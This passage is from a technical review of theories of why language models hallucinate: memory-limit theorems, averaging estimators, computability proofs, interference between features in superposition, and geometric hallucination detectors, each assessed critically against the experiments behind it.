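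Post-training weakens the premise that models are calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their tuned versions and found that tuning, combined with the usual chat format, raised calibration error by 15.8%. A larger error lowers the minimum hallucination rate that the theorems guarantee, but it doesn't necessarily lower the actual rate. The tuned models had become overconfident, which does little to help them avoid false statements.

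The remaining premise is that the model has to answer. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 version allows for training text that contains "I don't know", but a calibrated model will give that reply only about as often as it appears in the text. People seldom write that they don't know somebody's birthday. A base model that always abstained would make no errors, but it would be badly miscalibrated.

An assistant can decline to answer instead of imitating the text in this way. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, however many facts its database lacked. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A missing fact explains why an assistant cannot give the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one when it could decline. Kalai and colleagues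 blame that on tests that reward guessing.

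## Errors that remain when the training data are perfect

To decline questions about facts it never saw, a model must be able to tell which facts it did see. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, argue that this task alone is enough to cause hallucination. They assume that the training set contains every true fact and no false ones, and that any other statement counts as a non-fact. This leaves no missing mass, and a model with enough memory would never be wrong, so their result concerns models with too little memory.

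### Storing a list in too little space

Programmers faced this problem long before language models. A web browser, for example, may need to check addresses against a long list of dangerous sites without storing the whole list. The Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970, does this compactly. It starts as a row of zeros. For each item on the list, the filter uses several fixed formulas to compute positions in the row and sets those positions to one. To check an item, it computes the item's positions and accepts the item if they all hold ones.

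The filter always accepts an item on the list. It accepts an unlisted item only if the listed items happen to have filled all of that item's positions. With 10 bits per listed item and seven positions per item, it accepts about 0.8% of unlisted items.

Guo and Li treat a language model as a store of this kind and ask how well the best possible design could do. They consider only arbitrary facts, such as phone numbers. Memory means the amount of information about those facts that the model's parameters hold after training.

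Imagine an endless numbered list of random rules, each of which accepts a fraction q of all possible statements. The store only has to record the number of one rule that accepts every fact. A given rule accepts all n facts with probability qⁿ, so the search takes about 1/qⁿ rules, and writing down a number of that size takes n · log₂(1/q) bits. The rule also accepts a fraction q of the non-facts, because the search never tested it on them. The cost is therefore

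bits per fact = log₂(1/q)

Guo and Li proved that if facts are a tiny share of all plausible statements, a store that accepts every fact must also accept some non-facts. With 2 bits per fact, it accepts at least 25% of them. With 10 bits the minimum is about 0.1%, and each further bit halves it. If the facts are birthdays, even the best store with 2 bits per person accepts about 91 of the 364 wrong dates along with the right one.

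### Why a confidence threshold does not help

A language model can also give each statement a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true. The usual penalty is −ln x for a fact with score x and −ln(1 − x) for a non-fact, so a confident mistake gets a very large penalty. It might seem that the best store would give doubtful non-facts middling scores, so that a threshold could filter them out.

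Guo and Li proved that it does not. For any store that gives scores, the minimum memory per fact is

Σ F(x) · log₂(F(x) / N(x))

where F(x) is the share of facts with score x and N(x) is the share of non-facts with that score. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two sets of scores are. In the unique best solution, every fact gets the same high score, so the sum reduces to log₂(1/q), where q is the share of non-facts with that score. Non-facts with any other score do not affect the memory cost. The store can therefore lower their scores to 0, which removes their penalty for free, and no middling scores remain.

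With 3 bits per fact and equal numbers of facts and non-facts in the test, the best store gives a score of 0.89 to every fact and to one non-fact in eight, and a score of 0 to the other non-facts. A threshold of 0.9 rejects everything, while one of 0.88 accepts all the facts and that eighth of the non-facts. The store is still well calibrated on this test, since 89% of the statements scored 0.89 are true.

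### Why the store does not simply forget

A store with too little memory could instead keep an exact list of some facts and omit the rest. Suppose it has 3 bits for each of 10,000 identifiers chosen at random from 10^13 possible ones. An exact list of all 10,000 would take about 31 bits per identifier, so the store has room for fewer than 900. It has to give the omitted identifiers the same score as false ones because it cannot distinguish them. Its average penalty is at best 0.66, hardly better than the 0.69 from scoring everything 0.5. The store that accepts an eighth of the non-facts has an average penalty of 0.20.

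Forgetting is more attractive if the store only has to answer yes or no. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, give a simple limit for a store that accepts a fraction r of the facts:

q ≥ 2^(−(b + h)/r)

Here b is the number of bits per fact and h is −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r). The table shows the limit for 2 bits per fact.

| Facts accepted | Minimum share of non-facts accepted |
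|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 90% | 15% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.000004% |

A store can thus avoid most hallucinations by omitting half the facts, but only if this is done before or during training. If a trained store assigns the same score to all the facts and a quarter of the non-facts, rejecting half of these statements at random still leaves 50% of the facts and 12.5% of the non-facts accepted.

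The claim that hallucination is the best use of memory therefore depends on the penalty. The logarithmic penalty for confidently rejecting a true statement is very large, while a yes-or-no test counts this as one ordinary error. Under either penalty, the memory the store needs to eliminate hallucination while still accepting any fixed share of the facts grows without limit as the number of possible statements grows.

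### Tests on small networks

Guo and Li trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The networks had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters. Every training step included all the true strings and an equal number of new false ones, all correctly labelled. A shortage of data could not cause errors here, because each true string appeared 30,000 times during training.

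As the theorem predicts, some false strings scored as high as the true ones. When both kinds of error counted equally, the scores from the network with one parameter per string separated true from false strings by 1.81 bits per string. An ideal store with the same average penalties would need 1.61 bits, so the network was about 12% above the minimum. That ideal store would give about a third of all false strings the same score as the true ones. When errors on true strings counted four times as much, the network was 20% above the minimum, and the ideal store's share rose to 40%.

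When errors on true strings counted for little, the scores of both groups spread out instead of forming the sharp peaks the theorem predicts. Guo and Li attribute this to the design of the network. Their appendix gives the share of true strings among all possible ones as 0.003, but 15,145 out of 26^15 is about one in 10^17, so the number of possible strings in the experiment is unclear. When they made true strings 30% of all possible ones, the network's penalty fell but was 40% to 45% above the minimum. The theorem does not cover that case because it assumes facts are rare.

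In a second test, Guo and Li froze Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, and trained a small set of added parameters to recognise 10,000 facts. The facts were either random 13-digit identifiers or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. To make plausible false ISBNs, they kept the first four digits of real ones, randomised the next eight and recalculated the final check digit. The results were 14% to 22% above the minimum for both kinds of number. The model's earlier training helped it learn faster but did not let it store more facts with the same memory.

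These experiments tested the memory limit under favourable conditions. Every network learned from labelled non-facts and only had to judge whether a string was a fact, while a language model learns mainly from text and has to produce an answer. The experiments show that ordinary training can bring a network close to the theoretical optimum, including the false positives that come with it, but they don't show how many of a chatbot's errors come from a lack of memory.

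### Whether large models are short of memory

The small transformers stored about 2 bits per parameter, which agrees with earlier measurements by Allen-Zhu and Li on random data. At that rate, a model with 2 billion parameters could store 4 billion bits, enough for more than 400 million birthdays at about 8.5 bits each. A model hundreds of times larger would not obviously run out of space for the facts people ask about.

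Guo and Li reply that the usable memory is much smaller than the number of parameters suggests. Grammar, reasoning and other patterns help predict far more of the training text than any single fact does, so training favours them. Engineers also use techniques that reduce memorisation of the training data, because memorisation can make a model worse on new inputs. In the Qwen experiment, the added parameters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits each, about a tenth as much as those in the small transformers.

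Guo and Li also cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 made-up profiles. A model with about 253 million parameters got only about 40% of answers right for people who appeared four times in the training text. A model with 7.2 million parameters invented almost everything about the same people. Guo and Li regard this as the kind of error that limited memory produces.

The difference between the two models suggests that size matters. But at 2 bits per parameter, the larger model could store more than 1,000 bits per profile, far more than a few biographical details require. Four appearances may have been too few for the model to learn those details. In that case, the errors occur because the facts are rare in the training data, as in the accuracy studies of Kandpal and colleagues, even though no fact was missing.

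Adding text that contains a missing fact should help a model that errs for lack of data, but when the model has too little memory, new facts leave fewer bits for each one. For example, doubling the number of facts in a memory of fixed size cuts the bits per fact from 10 to 5 and raises the minimum share of non-facts the model accepts from 0.1% to 3%. Repeating a fact already in the data could still help if it led training to reserve more memory for such facts. An external source of facts avoids the limit because the model no longer has to store them.

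The memory theorem is "high-dimensional" only in the loose sense that the number of plausible statements is vast. It requires non-facts to far outnumber facts, but the formula does not contain the number of possible statements, so adding more non-facts raises the number accepted but not the share. With 10 bits for each of 10,000 identifiers, a store would still accept about 10 billion of the 10^13 possible identifiers. More dimensions inside the model should reduce these errors, because they usually come with more parameters and so more memory.

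### Rules and facts compete for space

Some real-world facts follow from others. Xu, Guo and colleagues extended the theory to a world with both arbitrary facts and rules. For example, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. A model that has learned the rule that a father's mother is a grandmother does not need to store this third fact.

They divide the information that a model retains about its training data into three parts: the rules, the arbitrary facts, and a record of which examples happened to be in the training set. The last part is of no use for telling true from false. If the model accepts all n arbitrary facts, and these are rare among plausible statements, the share of non-facts it accepts is at least

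q ≥ 2^(−(C − R − G)/n)

C is the total information the model can retain, in bits. R is the minimum it needs to recover the rules, and G is the minimum record of particular examples implied by the gap between its performance on training data and on new data. Suppose there are a million arbitrary facts and the model can retain 5 million bits. If all of them go to the facts, the limit is 3%. It rises to 12.5% if the rules take 2 million bits, and to 25% if a record of particular examples takes another million.

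A model can learn every rule, perform equally well on training and new data, and still hallucinate about arbitrary facts. Xu and colleagues call this "unwanted generalization", in which the model's confidence in known facts extends to similar false statements. Rules can still save memory overall, because one rule may replace thousands of separate facts.

The experiments used transformers of several sizes and a made-up network of relations between people or objects. The training data always included all the arbitrary facts, plus a varying number of facts that followed from rules. Small and medium-sized models usually made the fewest errors on arbitrary facts when the number of rule-based facts was intermediate, while this number mattered less for larger models. When the number of rules increased from 16 to 256 and then 6,400, with the same number of training facts, models of any given size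 made more errors.

This pattern is consistent with a competition for memory, but Xu and colleagues did not measure how much information each part took up. Learning more rules may also be harder and take more training, which would produce the same pattern without any shortage of memory. Their error count includes every false statement that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring true one, so a single badly learned fact can raise it sharply.

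### When the average of good answers is a bad one

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Hallucinations Bad Estimations?* that hallucination would persist even with unlimited memory. They consider a Bayes-optimal estimator, which makes the best possible prediction from the information available. If the penalty for an error is the squared distance from the right answer, the best prediction is the average of all possible answers, weighted by their probability. When a question has several distinct good answers, that average may not be one of them.

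Suppose good answers cluster around −5 and +5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best single prediction is 0. The probability density there is about 0.0000015 under either cluster, compared with 0.4 at a cluster's centre. Liu and colleagues define a hallucination as an output whose probability density is below some threshold δ under every possible explanation of the data. They proved that for any δ, infinitely many distributions make the optimal estimator hallucinate. More data would not help, because the estimator already has the exact distribution. The argument also works in one dimension, so it does not depend on high dimensionality.

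Liu and colleagues also derived a minimum probability of hallucination, assuming that the cluster centres vary independently around a common value. The minimum is a product of one factor per cluster. If the centres follow bell curves, each factor is below one third, so with five clusters the guaranteed minimum is at most 0.4%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this lower bound is loose.

The argument applies to systems that output an average, but a language model gives each possible token a probability and then picks one. If asked to name a primary colour, an ideal model might give red, yellow and blue a probability of one third each. Any of the three is a good answer, and the model never has to output a mixture. Liu and colleagues extend their proof to the penalty that language models use, but they measure error in the probabilities rather than in the token the model picks. The probabilities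 (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) differ from certainty about any one colour, but a user who reads "red" has not received a false answer.

Image generators are a closer match, because a diffusion model predicts an average at each of its many steps. But in the one-dimensional experiment by Aithal and colleagues, sampling with the exact score produced no samples between the clusters, so optimal predictions did not lead to hallucinations there.

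The experiments by Liu and colleagues provide little support for the stronger claim. They trained two language models further on 300 open-ended questions with two answers each, then measured how similar the models' answers on another test were to common wrong answers. For the larger model, with 7 billion parameters, the similarity rose from 0.19 to between 0.21 and 0.22 after four passes through the data. But they measured similarity by matching characters, and a true answer can share most of its characters with a false one.

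They also trained an image generator on photographs of cats and dogs. The share of its pictures that they counted as hallucinations fluctuated while the training penalty fell. Their criterion was strict enough to exclude about 10% of real test photographs in each class. Both experiments suggest that a lower training penalty does not guarantee fewer hallucinations, but neither tested an optimal estimator.

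### Proofs that every model must fail somewhere

The broadest claims that hallucination is inevitable come from computability theory, which studies what computer programs can do in principle. In 2024, Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli proved that for some definitions of the truth, any language model gives wrong answers to infinitely many questions. Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla reached a similar conclusion that year from the halting problem, which shows that no program can always tell whether another program will stop. Both results hold for any training data and model design.

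Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, give a short version of the first proof. Every language model is a program, and all programs can be put in a numbered list, as can all questions. They define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than what model 1 answers, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than what models 1 and 2 answer, and so on. Model 50 is then wrong on question 50 and every later question, and every other model is likewise wrong from the question with its own number onwards.

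The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers as ones the models do not give, so it does not imply that a model must get anybody's birthday wrong. It also counts wrong answers regardless of how often people ask the questions. An infinite set of questions can be extremely unlikely to come up. If question i has probability 1/2^i, for example, all the questions after the twentieth have a combined probability of less than one in a million.

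Suzuki and colleagues used this gap to prove that, for any definition of the truth and any distribution of questions, a suitable training method can almost certainly push the probability of a wrong answer below any chosen level. The method needs enough training examples, all with correct answers and drawn from the same distribution as the later questions. The inevitability proof still holds, because the model fails on infinitely many questions that hardly anyone asks.

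The method in their proof memorises every question and answer in the training data and gives an empty reply to anything else. Very long questions are rare, and there are only finitely many short ones, so a large enough training set will contain nearly every question that is likely to come up. An empty reply counts as a hallucination in this proof, although in practice it is closer to an abstention.

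The amount of data required grows exponentially with the length of the questions. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space gives about 4 × 10^28 strings of 20 characters, while the training sets that Brunello describes contain at most 15 trillion tokens. Suzuki and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid this exponential growth without assumptions about language. Real language has patterns that a model can learn, so they do not suggest that real models need this much data. They argue that if hallucination is a practical problem, the cause must be the data or the training method, not a law of computability.

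This reply supports the data hypothesis in principle, but it assumes unlimited memory. A rote memoriser has to store every answer it has seen, which a model in Guo and Li's theory cannot do. The two results are therefore compatible. Enough good data can make errors negligible if the model has enough memory to store what it learns.

### Error rates that more examples cannot lower

In a related branch of theory, the learner receives perfect examples forever. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's framework, a language is any infinite set of strings. An opponent secretly picks one language from a known collection and reveals its strings one by one, eventually including them all. After each string, the learner must produce another string from the same language that the opponent has not yet revealed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that if the collection is countable, meaning its languages can be put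 in a numbered list, some method makes only finitely many errors.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies larger collections of languages that no numbered list can cover. It shows that for every error rate above zero, such as 1% or 30%, there is a collection in which some method can achieve that rate in the long run but no method can do better. In the most extreme collection, for every method there is some language in which it fails to produce even one correct string.

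A learner can sometimes avoid errors by keeping to a small part of the language. The share of the language that it eventually produces is called its breadth. In one collection of languages, a method exists that makes only finitely many errors, but it produces a vanishing share of the language. Allowing more errors does not help any method to produce a larger share. In other collections, the minimum error rate and the maximum breadth can be set independently, with breadth up to one half.

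These minimum error rates remain even when the data are complete and true and memory is unlimited. But they occur only in uncountable collections of languages. The languages that computer programs can recognise form a countable collection, because programs can be put in a numbered list, and for countable collections the number of errors can be kept finite. The inevitability proof from computability theory has the same restriction, because it defines the truth as something no program can compute.

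The positive result for countable collections is no more practical. Its learner can be any mathematical function, even one that no computer could run, and "finitely many" errors could mean billions. The result also gives no general bound on when the errors stop, so it can't be used to predict how often a model will be wrong after training on a finite amount of text.

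## The arrangement of learned representations as the cause

The way a network encodes concepts could cause errors even if the training data contain every fact and the model has enough memory to store them all. Guo and Li's theorem gives how many bits of storage are needed, but it does not describe how a network arranges what it stores. If concepts share the same internal space, a combination of them can produce the same signal as an absent concept, and the model may then give a false answer about something it has learned well.

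### How concepts share a space

Many researchers assume that concepts are directions in a network's internal space, and that the representation of an input is the sum of the directions of all the concepts in it, each multiplied by its strength. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading of concept j along its own direction as

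reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

Here aⱼ is the strength of concept j, and the sum covers all the other concepts. The overlap vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two directions of length 1, so it is zero if they are at right angles.

The sum in the formula is the interference that comes with superposition, because a space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. An arrangement counts as superposition only if some method can still approximately recover the strengths of the concepts.

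*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with three concepts whose directions lie in a plane, 120° apart, so each pair has an overlap of −0.5. The table gives the readings when one, two or all three concepts are fully active.

| Active concepts | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
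| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many networks replace negative values with zero. After this step, the readings in the first row are exactly right, so three concepts fit into two dimensions without error as long as only one is active at a time. When two are active, each appears at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, which makes the input indistinguishable from an empty one.

Five concepts in a plane can also produce a false positive. If their directions are 72° apart, neighbours have an overlap of 0.31 and the other pairs −0.81. Suppose A and C are fully active and B, which lies between them, is absent. B then has a reading of 0.62, while A and C each have only 0.19, so a layer that picks the highest reading will pick the absent concept. Nothing in the value 0.62 shows that it came from interference, which could explain why errors of this kind would sound as confident as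 correct answers.

Training can favour arrangements in which concepts share dimensions because most concepts are absent from most inputs. In another example from Shi and colleagues, two concepts share a single dimension, one as positive values and the other as negative ones. The readings fail only when both concepts are present. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the other, this happens in one input in 10,000. A network that used the whole dimension for one concept would miss the other in one input in 100.

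Overlaps can be much smaller in a space with many dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues note that the language model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using a representation with 4,096 dimensions. For that many directions, the Welch bound requires the largest overlap to be at least about 0.015, compared with 0.5 for three directions in a plane. An overlap of 0.015 hardly matters for a single pair, but 1,000 concepts with that overlap, each at a tenth of full strength, could add 1.5 times full strength to the reading of an absent concept. Training keeps this interference low only for common combinations of concepts, so the explanation predicts errors mainly on inputs that activate unusual ones.

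### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

The most direct evidence that interference can cause errors comes from work on adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues built an artificial task in which each class has its own group of input numbers, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest total. Their network had to pass the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. Because the researchers knew the rule, they could recompute the correct class after each change to the input. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

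The best attack follows from the network's weights. The score of class k is wₖ · h, where h is the internal representation and wₖ is the direction for that class. To change the answer from class j to class k, an attacker has to raise the difference between the two scores, (wₖ − wⱼ) · h. If a matrix W turns the input into h, the most effective alteration of a given length is

δ ∝ Wᵀ (wₖ − wⱼ)

The attacker should change each input number in proportion to how far its direction points from class j towards class k. With superposition, the attacker also changes numbers that are evidence for unrelated classes.

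A standard step-by-step attack found nearly the same direction as this formula gives. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attack that follows the slope of a linear network should find nearly this direction with or without superposition.

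Changing the amount of superposition is a better test. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the layer as many dimensions as there were classes, the network placed the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any strength they tried. Accuracy under attack fell steadily as they added classes without adding dimensions. When they forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's input numbers.

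Interference could also explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Two networks with the same overlaps have the same best attacks, even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often the evidence for different classes occurred together in the training data. When the evidence was unrelated, networks with different random starting points learned different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the evidence was correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When it was correlated across all the classes, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

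### The same test on photographs

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and other collections of photographs. They inserted a narrow layer before the final scores and measured how each successful attack changed every class's score. An attack that made the network classify a truck as a car, for instance, also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship".

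With only 2 dimensions for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, the overlaps in the last layer predicted these side effects well, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation fell to 0.16 with 10 dimensions. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

A network can also be crowded without a narrow layer. The representation had 384 dimensions, but weight decay, a common training technique that keeps parameters small, reduced the number with substantial variation from 29 to 6. As this number fell, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The nominal size of a representation may therefore be a poor guide to how crowded it is.

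Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but they have not shown that it is necessary. Attacks still succeeded on the CIFAR-10 networks with 10 dimensions, where overlaps in the last layer explained little about the attacks. These attacks may have exploited interference in earlier layers, which the main experiments did not measure, or something else.

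### Changing robustness to see what happens to the overlaps

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested causation in both directions. They trained small networks to compress 100 features, each a single input value standing for a concept, into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such networks pack more features into each dimension when features are rarer, so Gorton and Lewis could control superposition by changing how often each feature was present. Across 30 networks, with each feature present between 100% and 10% of the time, vulnerability to adversarial examples mostly rose with superposition. It dropped temporarily when the network arranged features in opposite pairs, so the pattern of overlaps matters as well as the amount.

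This experiment changed the data along with the superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should, if anything, make a network harder to attack, which would hide part of the effect. They then held feature frequency fixed and used adversarial training, which produced networks that were more robust and packed fewer features into each dimension. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

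No method exists for directly adjusting superposition in a full-sized image network, so for ResNet18 Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a representation from a few directions chosen from a large learned set. The autoencoders rebuilt the representations of more robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. A strong attack also increased the average number of active directions in the last stage from 126 to 351, as the theory predicts if attacks work by activating many interfering features. A weaker one-step attack increased it only to 128.

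The ResNet18 results also fit Ilyas and colleagues' theory of fragile patterns. If adversarial training makes a network discard patterns that an attacker can reverse, the network has fewer patterns to store and its representations become less crowded. Less superposition would then be a result of robustness, not its cause. Both theories could also be right. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same pattern could be robust if its direction is at right angles to the directions that decide the label, and fragile if it overlaps with them.

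A 2026 study described by Shi and colleagues also weakens the autoencoder measurements. Autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests, so a good score does not guarantee that the directions are the network's own concepts. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot say how much of real networks' vulnerability comes from superposition.

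### Overlap that helps

Reducing interference may not always reduce errors. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues showed in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) that overlap can make a representation more accurate when concepts tend to occur together. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. The networks gave related words overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped them reconstruct "Christmas". The months formed a circle, with seasonal words near the months in which they are most common. In a passage that mentions every month, the months' effects on "Christmas" cancel out.

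With this kind of overlap, the presence of one concept partly signals a related one. This helps with text that resembles the training data, but a passage about December in a place where nobody celebrates Christmas could produce a false signal for Christmas. A negative offset before the step that removes negative values suppresses some of these false signals. Prieto and colleagues note that interference matches the true signal less well when the correlations in new text differ from those in the training data. The data determine which concepts overlap, so the geometry and the data are not independent causes.

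### How much of this applies to language models

None of these experiments involved a false statement by a language model. In Llama 3 8B's output layer, some overlap is unavoidable. In the other layers, researchers have to infer both the concepts and their directions, because nobody has a complete list of the concepts that a large model uses. A neuron that responds to several concepts does not prove superposition, since Shi and colleagues explain that this also happens when the concepts' directions are at right angles to each other but not aligned with individual neurons.

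*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, still lists superposition among the field's "core hypotheses". Even if large models rely on it, they may suppress interference well enough that it rarely changes an answer. Studies that look for a geometric pattern in false statements could reduce this uncertainty, but most measure something other than overlap between concepts.

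### Right and wrong answers to the same question

*A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (Ricco, Onofri et al., 2026) compared correct and false answers that the same model gave to the same question. Ten base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each answered 200 questions 150 times. The questions covered 100 recurring events in 2020 and 2022. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled the answers as correct, hallucinated or "unknown", and its labels matched human ones in about 88% of a sample of 1,000.

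The analysis covered only questions that a model had sometimes answered correctly. Ricco and colleagues reason that the model must have had the necessary knowledge, so its wrong answers came from failing to retrieve it. They found that correct answers generally lay closer together than hallucinated ones.

Ricco and colleagues measured these distances after passing the ten models' finished answers through SBERT, a separate network that turns a sentence into 384 numbers according to its meaning. Their result is therefore about the wording and meaning of the answers, and cannot show how concepts overlap inside the models that wrote them.

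The pattern also has a simpler explanation. A question about who won a race has one right answer, so correct replies resemble each other, while wrong replies can name many different people. The same pattern would appear if the model were guessing. If it spread 150 guesses evenly across ten plausible winners, about 15 would be correct, and these would form a tight group. Occasional correct answers therefore do not prove that the model had stored the fact.

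In the SBERT space, answers from different groups were on average only 1.13 times as far apart as answers from the same group. Along the single direction that best separated the groups, the ratio was 7.26. A large ratio is unsurprising, because with at most 150 answers in 384 dimensions, some direction can nearly always separate any two groups. A better test used labelled answers to find the direction and then classified other answers to the same question. It classified 87% of them correctly on average, so the difference between the groups is real. But Ricco and colleagues fitted a new direction for each model and question, and these directions may only have identified answers that named the right person or place.

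### A taxonomy based on clusters

A more ambitious proposal assigns different geometric patterns to different types of hallucination. Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, starts from the fact that tokens with related meanings tend to have similar internal representations, which form clusters. The taxonomy has three types:

- In centre-drift, the context is weak and the output drifts towards common, generic words.
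- In wrong-well convergence, the model settles on a cluster that makes sense by itself but does not fit the context.
- In a coverage gap, the request combines ideas in a way that the training data never did, so no cluster fits.

Korun found clusters in the token representations of all 11 models examined. This result is easy to obtain because the clustering method assigns each token to the nearest centre, so tokens will nearly always be closer to their own centre than to the average of the others. The study did not examine any hallucinations, and Korun notes that the measurements describe the structure of the representations, not whether a statement is true.

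In a follow-up, *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, Korun (2026) tried to produce each type with GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. Korun wrote 15 prompts for each type and had the model continue each one by 60 tokens. The prompt "It is" was meant to cause centre-drift, "The bank announced record levels of" to lead to the wrong meaning of "bank", and a prompt about the "xenoplasmic refractometry" of a geological period to hit a coverage gap. Korun repeated the experiment 20 times with each of two kinds of representation.

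The first kind was the vector, or fixed list of numbers, that GPT-2 assigns to each token whatever the context. The vectors of tokens generated from coverage-gap prompts were farther from zero than those in the other two groups. The difference from the wrong-well group was statistically significant in 18 of 20 runs, and in 14 after correction for multiple tests. The difference from the centre-drift group was significant in 13 runs, and in 11 after correction. The centre-drift and wrong-well groups did not differ reliably on any measure.

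The second kind of representation was the model's internal state just before it produced each token. The coverage-gap group had the shortest of these representations in 19 of 20 runs, but only by about 3%, and the differences were rarely significant. The taxonomy had predicted that coverage gaps would show low similarity to every cluster, but this measure did not consistently distinguish them in either kind of representation.

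The follow-up also identified a statistical mistake that could affect other studies. Each group contained about 900 tokens but only 15 prompts, and tokens in the same continuation depend on each other. For the internal states, tests that treated every token as independent gave significant results 4 to 16 times as often as tests that treated each prompt as one observation. In the most extreme case, Korun found a significant difference in 80% of runs when counting tokens and in 5% when counting prompts.

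Even the coverage-gap result may have little to do with hallucination. Its prompts contained rare or invented words, and rare words tend to have longer fixed representations. The model may therefore have continued technical text with more technical words. Korun acknowledges this problem and did not check whether the continuations were false.

A real coverage gap would also be hard to treat as an alternative to the missing-data explanation. The taxonomy defines it by combinations that are absent from training, so the unusual geometry would result from missing data, and adding those combinations should change the representation. A wrong-well error could happen even with complete data, but it is one of the two types that the experiment could not distinguish from each other.

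### What geometric detectors respond to

Engineers use geometric measurements to detect hallucinations without an outside source of facts. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested three of these measurements on Llama 3.1 8B. The hidden score measures how large a volume the representations of an answer's tokens span, matrix entropy measures how evenly those representations spread over different directions, and the attention score measures how much each token draws on itself instead of earlier tokens.

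Yeats and colleagues wrote questions about multiplication, the dates of historical events and the number of times a word appears in a list. They then wrote correct answers and several kinds of bad ones, and fed them to the model. The table gives the AUROC for all three subjects together. AUROC is roughly the chance that a measurement ranks a bad answer above a good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value near 0 means the measurement consistently ranks them the wrong way round.

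| Type of bad answer | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number (largest errors) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Several conflicting answers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Answer cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The measurements mostly detected answers that were off topic, contradictory or incomplete. They were close to chance at detecting a wrong number in a fluent, relevant answer, the kind of hallucination most like a false birthday. This was partly because a question's subject affected the measurements more than the answer's correctness did. When the questions were all multiplication, the hidden score reached 0.92 for the largest errors.

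Yeats and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each answer with six copies in which they raised or lowered the number by 1, 2 or 5. Correct numbers then stood out from their neighbours, and the hidden score and matrix entropy both reached 0.96 across the three subjects, even for the smallest errors. The model's internal state therefore carried information about whether a number was right.

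The geometry cannot have caused the errors in this experiment, because the researchers wrote the wrong answers themselves. The unusual representations arose when the model processed false text. A detector based on them can therefore work well even if the same geometry plays no part when a model produces a false statement.

### A direction that separates true from false text

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that much of what hallucination detectors use in a model's internal representations is a simple difference between averages. They fed factual and hallucinated answers from three datasets to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then averaged the internal representations of each group. The difference between the two averages is a single direction, the mean shift. A detector that used only this direction had an AUROC of 0.834, compared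 with 0.952 for a simple classifier that used all the dimensions. None of the more complicated designs they built for comparison did better than the simple classifier.

Removing the mean shift from the representations reduced detection to 0.499. This follows from the type of detector, so it does not prove that the direction is essential. The detector was a logistic regression, which separates two groups using a weighted sum. If both groups have the same average, the best weights in training are all zero, so removing the difference between the averages reduces such a detector to chance on any data. The result also applies only to detection, since the removal did not change the text the models generated.

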